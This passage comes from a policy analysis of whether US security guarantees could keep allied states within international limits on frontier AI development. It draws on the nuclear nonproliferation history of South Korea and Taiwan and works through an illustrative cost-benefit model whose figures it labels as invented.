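The ranking did not match US alliances. Nineteen NATO members, including Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, were in the middle group, while Ireland, which has no defence treaty with the United States, was in the top one. Poland could complain of unequal treatment, as South Korea had in 1975. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class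 status.

These measures called for allies to restrict what they sold to others, or limited what they could buy. An agreement like MIRI's would also call for them to restrict AI development at home.

### Britain's call for a compact

At least one ally is seeking international rules on its own initiative. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and Burnham wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact".

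The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The announced subjects include no ceiling on training or register of chips, so the proposal asks much less of governments than MIRI's draft does. Britain has not yet bound itself either. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

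## Whether alliance ties could keep allied states within AI limits

No published study appears to ask whether a guarantor could hold its allies to AI limits by making their protection depend on compliance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works deal with early attempts to control atomic energy, great-power rivalry, international institutions and domestic safety rules, and Hatz lists no lessons about alliance guarantees. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from the nuclear cases and from AI proposals made for other purposes.

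### Why it might work

Many allies would risk losing both American military protection and American technology if they broke an AI agreement. Japan, South Korea and Poland rely on American forces against nuclear-armed neighbours, and their companies rely on American chip designs, cloud services and models. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's compute for building AI models. Park Chung-hee faced a similar risk when he gave up the French reprocessing plant, because he relied on American troops near his border and American credits for his next reactor.

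An ally that left might also have nowhere else to buy AI chips. In the 1970s, by contrast, South Korea and Taiwan went from one nuclear supplier to another, and Washington had to persuade each seller separately. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, argues in a post on countries outside the agreement that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outsider could realistically produce the best AI hardware. The chips an outsider already had would gradually wear out.

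Large AI projects are hard to hide. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the biggest training run could need tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Scher and colleagues propose looking for chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Taiwan's secret reprocessing plant of the 1980s left far fewer traces than a project of that size would. But a run just above MIRI's ceiling would need far fewer chips, so an ally could hide it much more easily.

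Allies may also want the limits for their own sake. Belfield expects governments that regulate AI at home to oppose any "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. By 2024 eight American treaty allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Germany, had joined the United States in a network of government institutes that test AI models. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that most countries weighed the costs and benefits of nuclear weapons and decided against them. If allies decided against superintelligence in the same way, the United States would need little leverage over them.

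So far, U.S. allies have agreed only to measures less demanding than limits on AI. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and creates no treaty obligations. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control two of the tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply, did not sign. A government's willingness to test models and guard factories is weak evidence that it would stop its own companies from training better models.

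### A guarantor that is also a competitor

The United States kept its own nuclear weapons while asking its allies not to acquire them, and the NPT allowed this. The treaty could still achieve much of its purpose, because each country that went without nuclear weapons reduced the danger. A halt on superintelligence would fail if American companies kept developing it, even if every ally complied. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Pressure on allies would therefore matter only after the United States and China had committed to the halt themselves.

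Alliance ties have not kept allied states within AI limits. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, September 2026) said that neither the United States nor China was ready to slow down. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be prepared to threaten to sharply restrict trade to get a mutual deal.

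An agreement that froze an American lead in AI could look unfair to allies as well as rivals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Hatz recounts a common reading that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. South Korean ministers made a milder complaint in 1975, when Washington opposed their small plant but accepted Japan's large one. The NPT succeeded despite being unequal, but it did not require members without nuclear weapons to give up a major civilian industry.

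American promises might also lose value if the United States kept developing AI while its allies stopped. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how Washington could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles:

- In a "power shift", AI makes the United States so much stronger that the costs of breaking a promise, which restrain it today, come to seem trivial.
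- In a "type shift", the country's leaders change, or the same leaders come to want different things once they have more power.

Patell and Guest write about adversaries, but allies would have reason for similar doubts. A United States with such AI might have less need of foreign bases, or of Taiwanese and Korean factories, and so less reason to defend the countries that provide them. If the limits also bound the United States, this shift in power would not happen, and the security guarantee would keep more of its value. American compliance would therefore reassure allies in a way that stationed troops cannot fully replace.

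Allies would still need a way to check American assurances. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip that could prove how the owner had used the chip. In one version, two groups of countries that distrust each other would each build the tamper-resistant casing for the other's chips. An ally could then rely on the hardware instead of trusting the United States. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security designs are strong enough for this, so governments could not rely on such hardware soon.

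### Gains that protection cannot replace

Reassurance works on nuclear programmes because a security guarantee and a bomb both serve to deter attack. But most of what an ally hopes to gain from better AI is economic or scientific, and more American troops would not provide it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) contrasts AI, which is useful in almost every industry, with nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

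Washington could offer South Korea reactors without a reprocessing plant, and the country still got its electricity. An AI agreement, by contrast, would withhold some of the civilian benefits. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft agreement would forgo useful abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Existing models would remain available, so an ally would give up only the improvements that would have followed. Governments will disagree about how large those improvements would be, and those that expect the most from AI will be the hardest to keep in the agreement.

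The closest substitute is economic. In its post, the MIRI team suggests giving members access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Members could also ban imports of AI services from non-member countries. These measures are more like the fuel and loans of the 1970s than like troops.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test. A country either has a bomb or does not, but AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, at least short of superintelligence. This makes a threat to end protection over AI hard to believe, since a president might reconsider an alliance over a plutonium plant but probably not over a training run slightly above a numerical limit.

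### Allies that can press back

South Korea and Taiwan supplied nothing the American nuclear programme needed, but American AI companies now depend on factories in both. Taiwan is weak enough for the United States to threaten by Debs and Monteiro's measure, which compares an ally's strength with that of its enemies, but it would be much stronger in a negotiation over chips.

Scher and colleagues suggest that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might later join the United States and China on the Executive Council. Chip-making allies would have good reason to demand those seats before signing, because a cap on chip production would reduce American demand for new chips and so weaken the allies' bargaining power.

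Dependence on Taiwanese factories also weakens any American threat against Taiwan. Taiwan's government knows that a Chinese invasion would disrupt the supply of chips, so it might conclude that Washington was bluffing. It had no such reason to doubt American warnings in the 1970s.

### Companies, researchers and copied models

Government institutes ran the weapons projects in South Korea and Taiwan, so a president could order them to stop. Most advanced AI development is done by private companies, which can relocate. The MIRI team warns that if even a few leading researchers moved to a country outside the agreement, that country's AI projects could benefit disproportionately. Companies could also move forbidden research abroad, or lobby their governments not to join because foreign competitors would face fewer rules.

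The draft would bar citizens and companies of member states from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and fund safer work for former AI developers. Alliances could help with this part, since allied police forces and intelligence services already cooperate. A single insider, Chang Hsien-yi, gave the US government much of what it knew about Taiwan's last reprocessing plant, and an AI laboratory with thousands of employees has many more potential informants.

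Trained models are harder to contain than people. Anyone with enough chips and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. Good open models might also let a country meet most business and military needs without large stocks of restricted chips, according to AI Frontiers. Washington removed most of the spent fuel from Taiwan's reactor, but it could not recall a file that thousands of people had downloaded, so threatening to withdraw an ally's protection could at most prevent the next model.

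### Months instead of years

In November 1974 Kissinger's staff thought that South Korea could have a nuclear weapon by 1980. Seoul gave up the French plant fourteen months later. Those months gave American diplomats time to press Canada and France and to try again after Seoul refused twice.

Finke would let members leave an AI agreement on four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreement's ceiling and is starting to build. The fastest current plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows twelve months. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

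Washington would have only the same four months to change an ally's mind. Its dispute with Seoul lasted longer, even counting only from the first request to cancel the plant, in the summer of 1975. The comparison makes AI look somewhat faster than it is, because Finke's country already has its chips and would still need time to train a model after the building was finished.

Withdrawing protection takes longer than building a data centre. The division Nixon withdrew from South Korea left about a year after he decided to remove it, and leaving an alliance requires a year's notice. An ally could finish its training run before any American troops had left, so a threat to end protection could affect its decision only through what its leaders expected to happen later.

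Taiwan's military planned for a similarly short interval in the 1980s, and Washington responded by removing the means to build a weapon, so that any future attempt would take years. The MIRI draft applies the same logic by requiring a departing member to disable its registered chips during a twelve-month notice period. Finke's four-month exit makes it easier for cautious governments to join, but leaves much less time to stop a government that has decided to race.

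Even this warning may disappear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many sites will eventually allow developers to advance the frontier without big data centres. The MIRI team thinks a country with little compute would need many years to overcome its disadvantage this way, but it also expects the limits to become harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

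### When defence ties would tip the decision

The inequality used earlier for nuclear programmes also fits an ally that is thinking of leaving an AI agreement. B is now what the ally expects to gain from unrestricted AI development, after subtracting the dangers it sees. G is the value of the guarantor's protection, and r1 and r2 are the chances of receiving it if the ally stays or leaves. The cost of losing access to chips, cloud services and models is c. The ally stays if:

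(r1 − r2)G + c > B

All the numbers below are invented. The column headed "defence loss" gives (r1 − r2)G.

| Ally's situation | G | r1 | r2 | Defence loss | c | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, protection unaffected by leaving | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 30 | 45 | Leaves |
| Threatened, protection at risk | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 45 | Stays |
| Threatened, already doubts the guarantor | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 30 | 45 | Leaves |
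| Safe, protection at risk | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 30 | 45 | Leaves |
| Safe, heavier loss of compute | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 50 | 45 | Stays |
| Threatened, expects more from AI | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 70 | Leaves |

In the second row, the ally stays within the limits because of its defence ties. Its loss from losing compute is 30, which is 15 short of the 45 needed to keep it in, but the risk to its protection more than makes up the difference. For an ally with no dangerous neighbour, even certain abandonment would add only 8, for a total of 38. Only a heavier loss of compute can keep that ally in.

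The third row describes an ally with the doubts that have grown since 2016. It faces as much danger as the ally in the row above, but expects so little help that losing that help would matter little. Washington could still keep this ally within the limits by threatening almost certain abandonment (r2 below 0.15), though the threat might also lower r1. The ally in the last row expects to gain so much from AI that the same two penalties are not enough.

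Persuading an ally that the danger is greater can work as well as threatening it. If the first ally saw additional risks worth 20, B would fall to 25 and the ally would stay within the limits, even though no one had threatened to withdraw its protection. An ally that agreed with MIRI about extinction would put B below zero.

The formula assumes that all costs arrive at the same time. An ally planning a dash might discount the loss of new chips because it could finish before its old ones wore out. If it counted c as only 10 in the second row, the total would be 40 and it would leave. Aarne and Petrie conclude from their own model that broad agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though they acknowledge that the model treats governments' choices and the possible outcomes as binary.

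### Three ways to connect protection and limits

Governments could write a treaty clause under which the United States would defend an ally only while that ally kept within the AI limits. The warning would be unmistakable, whereas Kiesinger may have missed Rostow's in 1968. But adversaries would also know exactly when the United States might not fight. If a council led by the United States and China judged compliance, China could accuse Taiwan or South Korea of a violation to weaken its protection. And if an ally committed a small breach, the United States would have to either abandon that ally or show that it would not enforce the clause.

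An unwritten understanding would avoid some of these problems. American officials could warn an ally privately that its AI projects "could seriously affect" the relationship, in the words of the 1975 talking points for Seoul. They could then match the response to the breach, for example by delaying an arms sale. Secrecy might also help the ally's leaders give way, as it may have helped Chiang Ching-kuo in 1977. However, a new president could forget or reinterpret the understanding. China would also have little reason to trust a private American assurance that South Korea was complying, and might want inspections anyway.

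The third design would add protection for members instead of threatening to remove it. The United States, perhaps with others, would promise to help any member that came under attack or pressure from a state that had broken the limits. Scher and colleagues list "security" among the benefits of joining, which may include a promise like this. The design would raise r1 without changing existing alliances.

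Such a promise would add little for countries that already have a guarantee. In the first row of the table, raising r1 from 0.8 to 0.9 would add 10, for a total of 40, and the ally would still leave. A threatened country with no protector would respond more strongly. If joining raised its chance of protection from zero to 0.5, that alone would be worth 50, more than the 45 it could gain by staying out. The promise would therefore work better for recruiting new partners than for keeping existing allies within the limits, and it would oblige the guarantor to defend more countries when its current allies already doubt that it would defend them.

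Taiwan shows how dangerous a threat to remove protection could be. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that denying China chips "might incentivize the Taiwan invasion eventually", because Beijing would want to end the American advantage. He was discussing ch ​restrictions on China, not threats against allies, but a public American threat to stop protecting Taiwan would add to the temptation by making an invasion look less risky.

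A threat could also drive an ally out of both the alliance and the AI agreement. Without American protection, it would have more reason to develop AI for its own forces, and perhaps a nuclear weapon too. If the threat raised B from 45 to 65 in the second row, the total penalty of 60 would no longer deter the ally. There would then be fewer American officials and soldiers in the country to notice what it was doing.

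Restricting compute carries less of this risk. Under Belfield's plan, members could resume chip exports once a country complied again, while an ally that had watched American troops leave might never fully trust a promise to send them back. In all three designs, a guarantor would do better to use access to chips and services as leverage first, and to avoid threatening the defence commitment for as long as possible. Kissinger's officials made a similar choice when they used South Korea's reactor loans to apply pressure.

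### Nuclear analogies and a wartime coalition

Several scholars think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. An AI Frontiers article argues that export controls work only if members of the group control something that nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that test, but smugglers have moved many advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. The article recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization as models instead.

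In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner prefers preparing defences during "adaptation buffers", the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide spread. The MIRI team agrees that nonproliferation fails if the frontier keeps advancing, but replies that its proposed agreement would stop the advance.

Inspection is another difficulty. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because civilian and military systems are often identical, and inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies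 would join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets. A limit on all large training runs avoids part of the inspection problem because it applies to both civilian and military projects.

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* replies that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology was never clear either. Most proliferation crises were arguments about where that line lay, which governments settled by negotiation. South Korea's plant for "study and research purposes" is an example. Hatz adds that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

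For a guarantor, the critics' point about AI's many uses is more serious than their point about smuggling. Most allies have no chip industry of their own, and chips need to stay scarce only for as long as the agreement has to bind an ally. But however strictly the limits were enforced, allies would give up civilian gains that a security guarantee cannot provide.

*The Coalition* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) instead compares an AI agreement to wartime coalitions of rivals, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Nonproliferation keeps a weapon away from some countries while others have it, but the agreement MIRI proposes would stop every country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Coalition members also accept extraordinary costs. US spending on the Second World War peaked at more than 40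 per cent of annual GDP, so the essay argues that governments could forgo some economic growth to prevent superintelligence.

The comparison answers the complaint about fairness, since every member faces the same danger and gives up the same thing. It also makes threats of abandonment seem unnecessary, because a country that believes an enemy will destroy it does not need an ally to threaten it. But the essay concedes that people could object that the threat from AI is not clear, external or possible to defeat. Coalitions also tend to end when the danger that created them ends, while a halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades.

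The essay considers it plausible that either the United States or China will be fairly sure that superintelligence would be fatal, while the other has serious doubts about continuing and other governments and companies range from supportive to hostile. Some American allies could be among the hostile ones. Washington would then face governments that wanted what it was asking them to give up, as it did in Seoul and Taipei, but it would have only months to persuade them, and a civilian industry would be at stake.
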